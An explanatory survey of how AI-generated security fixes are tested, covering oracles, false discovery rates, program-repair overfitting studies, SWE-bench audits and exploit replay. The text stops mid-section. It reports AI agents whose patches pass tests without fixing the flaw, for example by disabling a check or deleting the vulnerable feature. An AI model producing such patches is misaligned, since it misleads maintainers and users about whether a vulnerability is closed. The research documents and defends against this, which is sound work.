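# Testing whether AI-generated security fixes close the vulnerability

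## What it takes for a fix to close a vulnerability

AI systems now write fixes for known security flaws in software. These fixes can be changes to source code, new configuration settings, or advice on which version to install. Some look right but leave the flaw in place. Testing a fix means checking whether the flaw is gone and whether the program still works.

The demand for AI-generated fixes comes from a backlog of reported bugs. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has run since 2016, looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of machine-made inputs until something breaks. It has reported tens of thousands of bugs in open-source software. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing*, a Google post on automated patches, that each report also creates work for the program's maintainers.

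### Vulnerabilities and the records about them

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This is roughly the definition in the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which keeps an international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, give each vulnerability an identifier such as CVE-2022-1276 and publish a record under it. The record must name at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, and it should list the versions that contain a fix. If a fix is incomplete, the organisation may treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with a new identifier, or file it under an existing one.

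Vulnerability records normally classify the type of flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, hard-coded credentials, where a password or key is written into the source code and no administrator can change it. A CVE number, by contrast, identifies one occurrence of a mistake in a real product. Much of the research on AI patches deals with memory errors in C and C++, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access.

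A security advisory is a notice to users that describes a vulnerability, the affected versions and what to do. *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), a draft from the industry standards body OASIS, defines a machine-readable format for advisories.

### What the AI system gets and what it returns

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system as taking in, at minimum, the vulnerable code and a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the flaw, and returning a patch, a change to the source code. Modern systems usually get more. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) lists a written description of the bug (often a GitHub issue), the whole code repository at a vulnerable version, and sometimes a PoC and instructions for building and testing the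 program. The harness is the software that provides this material, limits the AI agent's tools and, in a benchmark, scores the result.

There is often also a crash report from a sanitizer, a compiler tool that stops a program and reports the error when the program misuses memory. The report includes the crash stack, which lists the functions that were running when the program stopped.

*SoK*, a survey of automated vulnerability repair (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), points out that vulnerability repair typically starts from a single proof of concept (PoC), whereas ordinary program repair works from a suite of tests. The tests give the repair tool many examples of correct behaviour. A PoC shows only one thing the program must stop doing, so the tool has very little information about what the program must keep doing unless it looks for it.

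Researchers have studied patches more than other kinds of fix. An organisation that runs someone else's software often can't use a patch, and instead needs a changed setting, an upgrade to a fixed version, or written instructions.

### Taking a flaw out and covering it up

Remediation removes a vulnerability. A mitigation or workaround leaves it in the program but makes it harder or impossible to reach, for instance by blocking a network port or switching off the feature that contains it. OASIS defines a "vendor fix" as one that fully resolves the flaw unless the publisher notes otherwise, a "mitigation" as a measure that lowers the risk without resolving the flaw, and a "workaround" as a configuration that avoids exposure.

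Official vocabulary is otherwise rather loose. OASIS groups all three labels under "remediations". In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, *remediation* has two definitions. One is neutralising or eliminating a vulnerability or the likelihood of its exploitation, and the other is simply mitigating it. *Mitigation* also has two definitions, the narrower of which is a temporary reduction. Only the strict sense of remediation matters for grading a fix. A flaw that is still in the program has not been remediated, even if a firewall blocks attacks on it.

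Source code patches can also hide a flaw without fixing it, and this is harder to see. For example, an image viewer might read a width and height from the start of each picture file and multiply them to work out how much memory to reserve. If the numbers are very large, the multiplication overflows and wraps around to a small value, so the viewer reserves too little memory. The error becomes visible only several functions later, when the code that copies in the pixels runs past the end of the reserved memory and the sanitizer stops the program.

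The crash happens in the copying function, but its root cause, the defect that makes the vulnerability possible, is the multiplication. The function that contains the multiplication may have finished long before the crash and so be missing from the crash stack. Li and colleagues note that crash points often differ from the places where a programmer can repair the flaw. Adding a size check to the copying function stops this crash but doesn't protect a thumbnail function that writes to the same undersized memory. If the copying function were the only route to that memory, the check would work until somebody added another. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) therefore says that a good patch should repair the faulty invariant at its source. An invariant is a condition that the rest of the program relies on as always true, in this case that the reserved memory is big enough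 for the picture.

### Two conditions for a correct fix

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 213 patching tasks in C and C++, defines two exact conditions that a fix must meet to close a vulnerability.

- The security condition: any input that triggers the flaw in the vulnerable program must no longer cause a sanitizer error in the patched program. The patched program may reject the input or process it safely.
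- The semantic condition: on any input that the correctly fixed program accepts, the patched program must give equivalent output, and must do so without a sanitizer error.

The "correctly fixed program" in the semantic condition is the original program with a reference fix applied. The reference fix is the one a benchmark treats as correct, usually the maintainers' own, sometimes corrected by hand. The unpatched program would be a poor standard because the flaw may have made it handle harmless inputs incorrectly too.

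Li and colleagues instead list three conditions: the patch fixes the given flaw, introduces no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserves the original function. The second condition is needed because an attacker's input that did no harm before the patch might do harm after it. The other two conditions don't cover such an input, since it neither triggers the old flaw nor is a legitimate use of the program.

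Both PATCHBENCH conditions contain the word "any", so testing cannot fully establish either one. There are too many possible inputs to try. For example, Yu and colleagues reproduce a test for a buffer overflow in Exiv2, a tool that reads the data attached to photographs. The file that triggers the overflow is 225 bytes long. There are 256^225 possible files of that length, more than 10^541, and Exiv2 also accepts files of other lengths. Shen and colleagues rely on the inputs that two ten-minute rounds of fuzzing find. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that attacks each patch again after accepting it. These attacks defeated accepted patches in 41% of runs. Even with this extra step, the paper describes its method as bounded testing, not a proof that a patch is complete.

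The semantic condition also requires someone to know what the program is supposed to do, a difficulty that more computing power would not remove. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit with PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which a candidate patch and the reference fix behave differently. The auditors manually reviewed 77 patches with suspicious differences. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Those patches were for general software issues, but nothing suggests that intended behaviour is any clearer in security work.

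### Oracles and their errors

Since nobody can check the conditions themselves, every experiment relies on a stand-in. Software testers call it an oracle: whatever decides in a test whether a fix counts as correct. Le and colleagues sort the common automated ones by what each can settle. A build settles whether the code still compiles. Replaying the PoC settles whether the known input still crashes the program. The regression suite, the project's tests as they stood before the fix, settles whether behaviour that somebody had already thought to test survives. A developer test, one that the maintainers added along with their own fix, settles whether the patch behaves as they intended on inputs close to the bug. (Yu and colleagues call this last kind a PoC+ test.)

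A patch is plausible if it passes every check applied to it, whether or not it is correct. Patch overfitting occurs when a patch passes the available tests without fixing the defect in general. An exploit variant, a different input that triggers the same flaw, often exposes overfitting.

An oracle can err by passing a wrong patch or by failing a right one. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes the usual replay-based oracles as "complete but not sound", meaning that they pass every right patch but also some wrong ones. The claim that they pass some wrong patches is well supported, but more demanding checks can also fail right ones. For example, Yu and colleagues reproduce a developer test from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, for a call that used to crash the program when given bad arguments. The test requires the call to raise a TypeError, so a patch that raised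 a different error would fail despite being just as secure. People may disagree about whether it should fail, since callers may depend on the error type. Other rejections are accidental. Le and colleagues describe a correct fix that the harness scored as a failure because the agent had added its own test to the same file as the maintainers' test.

### What can come out

Four invented patches for the image viewer show the possible outcomes.

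| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Clean fix | Computes the size without overflow and rejects only pictures that do not fit in memory |
| Fix that breaks behaviour | Refuses every picture more than 10,000 pixels wide or high, including genuine panoramas |
| No fix | Adds a check to the copying function; the thumbnail function still overruns |
| New flaw | Corrects the size, but copies the file's name into an error message with too little room for a long name |

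Patches in all four categories could stop the original exploit, so a test that only replays it would score them the same. The categories also overlap, since a patch can leave the original vulnerability open and introduce another. Defective security patches predate AI-generated fixes. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one.

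### The false discovery rate

To measure how far a lenient check misleads, researchers apply a stricter one to the patches that the lenient check accepted. The false discovery rate is the share that then fails:

false discovery rate = (patches that pass the lenient check and fail the stricter one) ÷ (patches that pass the lenient check)

Suppose an AI system writes 100 patches. Of these, 90 stop the exploit, and 60 of those 90 also pass a stricter check. The other 30 stop the exploit but fail the stricter check, so the false discovery rate is 30/90, or 33%. The calculation leaves out the 10 patches that didn't stop the exploit, because nobody would have accepted them.

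Real results are similar to the invented ones or worse. The newest model that Le and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time and passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*). Yu and colleagues ran three repair systems and got 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developer tests.

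Some papers instead report an inflation factor, which is the lenient success rate divided by the strict one. In the invented example, it is 90/60, or 1.5. Shen and colleagues compared PoC replay with their full set of checks and found an average inflation factor of 1.83 across 11 AI agents, which corresponds to a false discovery rate of about 45%. These percentages come from different bugs and different stricter checks, so they shouldn't be used to rank the systems.

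The rate's accuracy also depends on the stricter check. The rate comes out too high if that check rejects correct patches and too low if it accepts incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues manually reviewed the 1,702 patches that had passed the developer tests and judged 172 of them incorrect because they bypassed a check in the program with an ad hoc trick.

### Why a wrong fix can be worse than none

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's 2026 guidance for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), advises developers not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. A fix may cover only a special case, add a new vulnerability, or interfere with the program's purpose. The guidance rates AI as especially good at flaws that can be fixed by changing one line or a few adjacent lines, but says it has trouble with complex ones, citing among other things a disputed study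 by the security company 1Password. It also relies on PATCHBENCH, where the best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks and all 11 agents failed on the same 67.

Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the proof-of-concept exploit but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and masks the underlying flaw. "Strictly" seems too strong, since a patch that blocks the one published exploit still makes an attacker work harder, and it might be welcome if it is openly labelled as a mitigation.

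An open vulnerability has a ticket, and someone may be monitoring the affected system or keeping it off the network. If a wrong patch is labeled a fix and the ticket closes, those precautions end, and the crash that would have reminded people of the flaw no longer occurs. A maintainer who accepts and ships the patch also misleads every customer who reads the advisory, because under the OASIS format a vendor fix is assumed to fully resolve the vulnerability.

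## Program repair research on fixes that pass the tests and are wrong

Researchers had automatic program repair tools well before language models could write code. They usually graded a repair by running the same tests that the tool had used to find it. In 2015, two groups checked such repairs in other ways. One found that nearly all the repairs it checked were wrong, and the other found that a typical repair failed a quarter of the tests in a second set that the tool had no access to.

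### How GenProg searches for a patch

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method behind GenProg, a tool that repairs C programs. GenProg produces many candidate patches, tests each one, and keeps one that passes, an approach called generate and validate. The user supplies the source code and a set of tests, at least one of which must fail because of the bug. The passing tests stand in for everything the program should keep doing.

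Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe the search as a loop:

1. Run all the tests and record which statements each one executes. Statements that only failing tests reach get a weight of 1.0, statements that both failing and passing tests reach get 0.1, and statements that no test reaches get 0.
2. Create a population of candidate patches by random edits. GenProg picks a statement, favouring high weights, and deletes it, replaces it, or inserts another statement in front of it. Any new statement is a copy of one from elsewhere in the same program.
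3. Apply each candidate and score it by the tests it passes. To save time, GenProg runs only a random sample of the tests that passed originally, but it runs all the ones that failed and counts those double.
4. Select high scorers, exchange edits between pairs of them, and mutate the results again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a candidate passes every test or the time runs out.

Copying existing code can repair a program because a check missing in one place is often present in another. In *GenProg*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) describe a small web server that did not check the length stated in an incoming request. A negative length made the server write past the end of its memory, which an attacker could use to take control of it. GenProg found a length check in another of the server's functions and copied it across.

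In the same example, the failing test sent a malicious request and checked that the server was still running afterwards. A server that ignored all requests would pass that test, so the user also needs a passing test that fetches an ordinary page. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues tried some of GenProg's repairs on fuzzed inputs and on variants of the original attack, and tentatively concluded that the repairs did not work only on the exact input from the failing test.

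The larger experiment by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues covered 105 bugs in eight open-source programs with 10,193 tests in total. They reported repairing 55 of the bugs, at an average cloud computing cost of $7.32 each. Studies of two similar tools reported comparable success on bugs from the same set: RSRepair, which replaces the breeding step with random search, repaired 24 out of 24, and AE repaired 54 out of 105.

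### What was in the patches

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, took the 414 patches that GenProg had produced for its 55 bugs, recompiled the programs and compared their output with the correct output. Of these patches, 304 gave a wrong result on at least one test they had supposedly passed, which left only 110 that were plausible.

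These patches passed because of faults in the test set-up. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, the conventional signal for success, and did not check the image it produced. The script that tested the PHP interpreter was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that damaged PHP badly enough could crash the script in a way that the test harness counted as a pass.

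Of the 110 plausible patches, 5 were correct, a false discovery rate of 95%. Those 5 patches fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. For every plausible patch they judged wrong, Qi and colleagues wrote a new test that exposed the error and that the developers' version of the program passed. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes in functionality rather than defects.

Most of the wrong patches removed or skipped code. Although some of the code was untidy, 104 of the 110 plausible patches amounted to a single deletion or a single inserted statement that skipped the code after it. In a common case, only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without causing any other test to fail.

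Some of these deletions created security holes. One libtiff bug was a badly written integer overflow check that fired when it shouldn't have. The test suite tested the false alarm but not a real overflow, so the patches removed the check. This brought back CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability that lets a remote attacker run code.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how well deletion alone would perform. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return into a function, or deletes a statement. It tries these edits on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the bug and accepts any patch that passes the tests.

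| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the tools designed to repair code. Its patches often point to the exact lines at fault, which can help a developer, but most are not fit to ship.

Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added their new tests, and reran GenProg wherever it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests to catch those as well, it found none. The stronger tests were still useful for grading, because they exposed the wrong patches.

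### Testing with a second set of tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues borrowed a method from machine learning, using one set of tests to find the patch and a separate, held-out set to grade it. Few programs have the two thorough, independent test suites this requires, so they used 998 buggy versions of six small programs from homework in an introductory C course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment text. The researchers produced the other mostly by running KLEE on a correct solution. KLEE analyses a program's code and generates inputs to reach every branch.

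Researchers gave GenProg a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests for 778 of the buggy programs. It found at least one patch for 59.9% of the programs. By definition, every patch passed all the tests GenProg was given, but the median patch passed only 75.0% of the held-out tests. The median was the same for RSRepair, then called TrpAutoRepair.

More complete test suites led to better patches. The origin of the tests also mattered. When the researchers swapped the suites and GenProg searched with the KLEE tests, its patches did much worse on the held-out tests. Trimming each patch to its smallest working form did not reduce overfitting, and neither did running several GenProg patches for the same bug side by side and taking the most common answer.

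The students also overfitted. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, and their fixes did not generalise significantly better than the tools' patches. Overfitting is therefore not limited to automated tools, although first-year students fixing programs of about 20 lines are a weak standard of comparison.

One of the homework programs returns the median of three numbers. A student's version handled every ordering of three different numbers except the one where the second is the smallest and the first is the largest. In that case it reached the end without returning anything. GenProg, working from the KLEE tests, produced this patch (with the variables renamed here):

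```c
int med(int a, int b, int c) {
    if (a == b || a == c || (c < a && a < b)) return a;
    if (b < a) return c;                       /* new line */
    if (b == c || (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a)) return b;
    if (a < c && c < b) return c;
}
```

The new line returns `c` whenever `b` is smaller than `a`, which is right for the missing case but wrong for two other orderings. GenProg also removed a condition from the first line that had handled one of those two orderings.

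| Input | Correct median | Student's version | GenProg's patch | In the tests GenProg used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | nothing returned | 1 | Yes |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | nothing returned | 6 | No |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | No |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | No |

The patch passes all six KLEE tests. Three of them contain repeated numbers, and only one has `b` smaller than `a`, so any line that gave the right answer on that input would have passed. The patch passes five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the unrepaired program.

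### Why wrong patches outnumber right ones

The median example had a weak test suite, but large projects with many more tests have the same problem. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the correct and plausible patches that two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, could find. They used the 69 genuine bugs from the GenProg set and 16 settings for how widely the tools searched.

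For 45 of the 69 bugs, the search space contained no correct patch under any setting. For 15 of the remaining 24, no search space contained more than one correct patch. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds of times more common than correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. If a bug has one correct patch and 300 wrong ones that pass, a tool that tries candidates in random order and stops at the first one that passes will find the correct patch in about one of every 300 runs.

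The exception was PHP, where wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by only tens to one. PHP's test suite had at least ten times as many tests as any other in the set. For three PHP bugs, every patch that passed the tests was correct.

When the repair tools SPR and Prophet were allowed to try more kinds of edit, they could generate correct patches for more bugs, but they often found fewer correct patches. The extra candidates took time to test, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the tools reached a correct one.

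GenProg also had little to guide its search, because most of its bugs came with a single failing test and the unpatched program already passed the others. Qi and colleagues point out that counting passed tests then gives a partial repair the same score as no repair, so the search becomes little better than random.

Long and Rinard conclude that repair tools need information from outside the test suite. One of their examples, from security, is ClearView, an earlier tool that monitors a program during normal use, identifies conditions that always hold, and enforces them when an attack breaks one. It stopped attacks on 9 of 10 vulnerabilities after trying at most three patches for each. Qi and colleagues judged at least 4 of those patches correct, which suggests that stopping an attack is easier than writing a correct patch.

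Le, Thung and colleagues tested tools that work out a patch from logical constraints instead of searching by trial and error. These tools also produced overfitted patches, both on the student programs and on a second set of small programs.

### Detecting overfitted patches automatically

If tests can't reliably separate correct patches from wrong ones, researchers need another way to do it. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes two common practices. In one, the researchers who built a repair tool label its patches by hand, so they are judging their own work. Labeling by hand is also slow. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), which rebuilt GenProg and Kali for Java, had only one analyst assess each patch because the work was so tedious.

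The other practice is to generate a new test suite automatically. Inputs are easy to generate, but each test also needs the correct output. A researcher with a reference fix can run it and record its outputs. Without one, the obvious source is the unpatched program, whose outputs are reliable except where the bug affects them. These tests can catch a patch that breaks working behavior, but they do little to show whether the patch fixed the bug. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) evaluated adding generated tests during repair on 224 Java bugs. The extra tests could change which patch the repair process produced, but they were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

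Memory errors are a partial exception, because a sanitizer error indicates a bug regardless of what the program should have output. A generated input can therefore test the security condition without anyone knowing the correct output, but it cannot test the semantic condition this way.

Some tools assess the patch itself. Prophet learned from past human fixes what successful patches tend to look like, and it tries the most promising candidates first. For 15 of the 19 bugs with a correct patch in its basic search space, the first patch to pass the tests was correct. For SPR, which ranks the same candidates by hand-written rules, the number was 11. *Invalidator* (2023) assesses correctness by combining analyses of a patch's behaviour and its code.

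Another approach is to compare a patch's behaviour with that of the reference fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) introduces PatchDiff, the tool used in the audit mentioned earlier, for this purpose. PatchDiff traces how the existing tests reach the changed code, shows a language model both patches, and asks for a test that passes under one and fails under the other. It then runs each such test 20 times on both versions and discards those with inconsistent results.

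Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 patches that had passed their benchmark's tests. PatchDiff found a behavioural difference in 56 of them. The other two found none, largely because Pynguin could produce tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for only 40.

A difference makes a patch suspicious but doesn't prove it wrong. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 77 suspicious patches by hand, they could not decide on 51. PatchDiff also needs a reference fix, so it is useful for auditing a benchmark but not for a maintainer facing a new bug.

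### Language models and SWE-bench

By 2025 the field had moved to language models and to a benchmark called SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. An AI agent gets an issue description and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch. The harness then runs failing tests that the patch should make pass, along with tests that should keep passing.

OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The developers mainly looked for vague descriptions and tests so specific that they would reject a correct patch. The screening was not designed to find tests that were too weak.

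Wang and colleagues examined the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's harness runs only the test files that the maintainers changed in their own fix. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's tests instead, and 7.8% of the passing patches failed. The best agent's score fell from 62.2% to 57.0%.

Using PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues then found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference fix. Running all the existing tests would have missed most of these. They reviewed a sample by hand and judged 22 patches certainly wrong. Half of those did what the issue asked but broke something else, and another 6 fixed only part of the problem. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. The estimate is cautious, since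 the share would be nearer 30% if all the patches they were undecided about were also wrong.

One of the wrong patches resembled those in the 2015 studies. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected points with ordinary coordinates. The maintainers corrected the check. The agent turned it off in that mode, much as GenProg had done in libtiff, so the error message went away and SymPy began to accept imaginary coordinates.

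In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) strengthened SWE-bench's tests by having a language model write more for each task, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. They reviewed by hand every case where a passing patch and the reference fix gave different results, and found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On the affected tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong in SWE-bench Verified, and 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in SWE-bench Lite, a separate selection of 300 tasks. These rates apply only to tasks already known to have weak tests, so they are a poor guide to the rate across the whole benchmark.

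In one of these tasks, the charting library seaborn had to fit a curve through data with missing values. The maintainers' test had gaps in both the x and the y values. An agent from IBM removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the resulting lists differed in length. The patch passed that test but failed another in which only x had a gap. It may also have a worse flaw that neither test covers. If x and y have the same number of gaps but in different rows, removing them separately pairs the wrong points, and the user gets a wrong curve with no warning.

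Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found that the harness was parsing test logs incorrectly. When a test's entry ran over two lines, the harness could record a comment as the test's name. Correcting this changed the records for more than half of the tasks and exposed more wrong patches that had counted as passes. The correction and the new tests together identified 345 wrong patches across the two selections. This affected about a quarter of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and the agent in second place moved up to tie for first.

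SWE-bench remains influential despite these audits. Le, Shi and Xing describe it and its successors as the de facto standard for evaluating new models. They object that a leaderboard scores a patch a maintainer would have accepted the same as one that merely disables the faulty feature or one the agent copied from a leaked answer.

### Whether language models overfit less

The older results may be too pessimistic about repair tools built on language models. Yu, Shi and colleagues, who work on security patches, cite recent research suggesting that these tools are less closely fitted to a single project because the models have trained on many codebases.

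The audits also suggest that agents' plausible patches are wrong less often than GenProg's. About 95% of GenProg's were wrong, against an estimated 11% for the agents on SWE-bench Verified. The bugs and the checks were different, but those differences are unlikely to account for a gap that large. Part of the reason may be that GenProg had no information about the bug except the tests, and it kept editing until they passed. An agent on SWE-bench reads a description of the problem, and the harness adds the maintainers' new tests only after the agent has finished. Most of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues confirmed had at least fixed part of the problem.

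This argument is weaker for security repair, because an agent often has the proof of concept and can rerun it after every edit until the crash stops. That makes its situation closer to GenProg's. Yu, Shi and colleagues object that the encouraging research largely leaves out C and C++ and doesn't explain why patches pass tests while missing the root cause. They suspect that familiarity with common vulnerability patterns may even lead models to treat symptoms. Their own experiment found a 42% false discovery rate.

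Le, Shi and Xing found that newer models pass developer tests only slightly more often than older ones. They also warn that models could learn to overfit through training. AI developers increasingly train models on agent runs that passed a benchmark, so the next model can learn to imitate a wrong patch that passed.

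## Replaying the known exploit against the fixed program

The simplest way to check a security patch is to run the known exploit again and see whether it still works. Most benchmarks of AI-written patches start with this check, and some use no other.

### The steps

1. Build the vulnerable version of the program, with a sanitizer switched on if the flaw is a memory error.
2. Run the PoC on that build and confirm that the exploit works.
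3. Apply the patch to the source code.
4. Rebuild the program with the same settings. A patch that doesn't apply or compile fails here.
5. Run the same PoC with the same command.
6. Read the sanitizer report, or whatever else shows whether the attack succeeded.

Step 2 is necessary because many PoCs don't work as published. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which nearly 40% of vulnerability disclosures had no working PoC or needed manual repair. It also cites findings that bugs with detailed instructions fail to reproduce more than half the time unless the compiler flags, library versions and operating system match exactly. If the PoC never worked, every patch would appear to work. Changing the settings in step 4 could also stop the crash, regardless of the patch.

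*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a step to guard against this. After the replay, an AI worker removes the patch and reruns the PoC, which must succeed again. All 23 patches in a small trial passed. However, the researchers took the results from the AI worker's own transcript and did not repeat the runs themselves.

A replay can also produce no usable result, so *P2Patch* allows three outcomes: reproduced, blocked and inconclusive. A timeout or a failed build counts as inconclusive because the exploit was not properly tested. If the program never started, a script that only searches the log for a sanitizer error would find none and wrongly record a successful fix.

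### Exploits that work only some of the time

Some flaws don't appear on every run. A race condition, for example, causes a failure only if two operations happen in the wrong order. Le and colleagues therefore run each PoC ten times and fail the patch if any run ends in a crash related to the vulnerability.

The more often an exploit works, the fewer replays are needed to expose a useless patch. If the unpatched program crashes in 30% of runs, a useless patch passes one replay 70% of the time but passes ten replays only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). If the program crashes in only 5% of runs, a useless patch still passes ten replays about 60% of the time (0.95^10). These figures assume that the runs are independent. The number of replays should therefore depend on the crash rate in step 2.

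Repeating the test takes a long time for very large programs. *kAgent* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests patches for the Linux kernel by running a crash-triggering program until the kernel crashes or ten minutes pass. Compiling the kernel took another 15 to 20 minutes, according to *KGym* (2024), which describes the earlier test platform that *kAgent* builds on. Bad patches usually failed in the first couple of minutes of the replay, so good patches took the longest to check.

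### What counts as a pass

For memory errors, a fix normally passes if the sanitizer reports no error when the program processes the PoC, so a program that rejected every input would also pass.

Sanitizers don't detect most web and logic flaws, because these flaws don't crash the program. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoices, for example, keeps running normally. Researchers instead write an exploit test, which several papers call a proof-of-vulnerability (PoV) test. It attempts the attack and checks for its effect. By convention, the test fails on the vulnerable version, where the attack works, and passes on the fixed version.

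*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) describes several flaws in Java programs that need such tests. The table lists them with a memory error for comparison.

| Flaw | What the replay does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | Feeds the PoC to a program built with a sanitizer | No sanitizer error |
| Infinite loop | Sends the input that made the program hang | The program finishes within a time limit |
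| Weak encryption mode | Alters an encrypted message, then tries to decrypt it | The program refuses the altered message |
| Unsafe XML parsing | Opens an image file that refers to a private file on the computer | The private file's contents do not appear |

The infinite loop is an exception to the rule about timeouts, because here the hang is the harm that the exploit causes.

Some web flaws can be exploited only after earlier requests have set up the right state, for example by creating an account, logging in and changing a setting. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026), which describes a system for reproducing published vulnerabilities, says that a single PoC run cannot replay flaws that depend on such state. The system uses a separate verifier instead of relying on the exploit agent's own report of success. Where necessary, the verifier also requires a comparison that rules out normal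 behaviour, since an administrator, for example, may be able to read a private file without exploiting anything.

### SEC-bench in 2025 and 2026

SEC-bench is a benchmark built around replaying a single PoC. Lee and colleagues started with 898 candidate vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. AI agents built each program, found or wrote a PoC, and prepared a reference fix. The PoC step was the hardest, with a success rate of 39.4%. The agents completed all three steps for 200 vulnerabilities from 29 projects.

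Two of the researchers then inspected the results by hand. Each reference fix had to meet three conditions: the PoC triggered a sanitizer error before the fix, the fix applied cleanly, and the PoC triggered no error afterwards. They corrected 17 cases that did not meet these conditions. They also checked that the reference fixes did not simply remove the vulnerable code.

The benchmark's scoring has no such safeguard for the patches it evaluates. An AI agent's patch succeeds if it compiles and the sanitizer no longer reports the vulnerability when the original PoC is run. An agent could therefore delete the vulnerable feature and still pass.

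Even so, scores at publication were low. The open-source agent OpenHands, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the highest score across all 200 tasks, at 34.0%. On a subset of 80 tasks, Lee and colleagues tested each of three agents separately with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and scores ranged from 11.2% to 33.8%.

Many of these failures had little to do with security. About 62% of OpenHands's failures were patches in an invalid format, which never reached the replay. For one vulnerability, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines, while the other two agents changed fewer than ten. Other patches compiled but did not stop the exploit, often because the agent had misidentified the root cause. For a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, one agent traced the problem to a single file, while the reference fix changed three.

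Scores were much higher by 2026. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, with a budget of $5 per task, and it passed 97.3%. The benchmark had grown to 300 tasks, so this score is not directly comparable with the earlier one, and the model may have remembered some of the patches from its training data. But agents have clearly become very good at stopping a known crash, which also makes this check less useful for comparing them. On PATCHBENCH, the same agent stopped the original exploit in 97% of tasks but satisfied the full set of checks in 59%.

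Newer benchmarks add tests beyond replaying the original proof-of-concept exploit (PoC). Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) replays the PoC, then compares the patched program with the maintainers' fixed version on inputs the agent has not seen. In November 2026, GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon 77.86%. These scores don't measure patching ability alone, because they combine 56 patching tasks with 60 tasks in which the agent must write a PoC, and they count refusals as failures.

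### Single attempts at Java vulnerabilities

Two studies asked models to patch Java code without letting them run anything. Both used Vul4J, a collection of real Java vulnerabilities that come with exploit tests.

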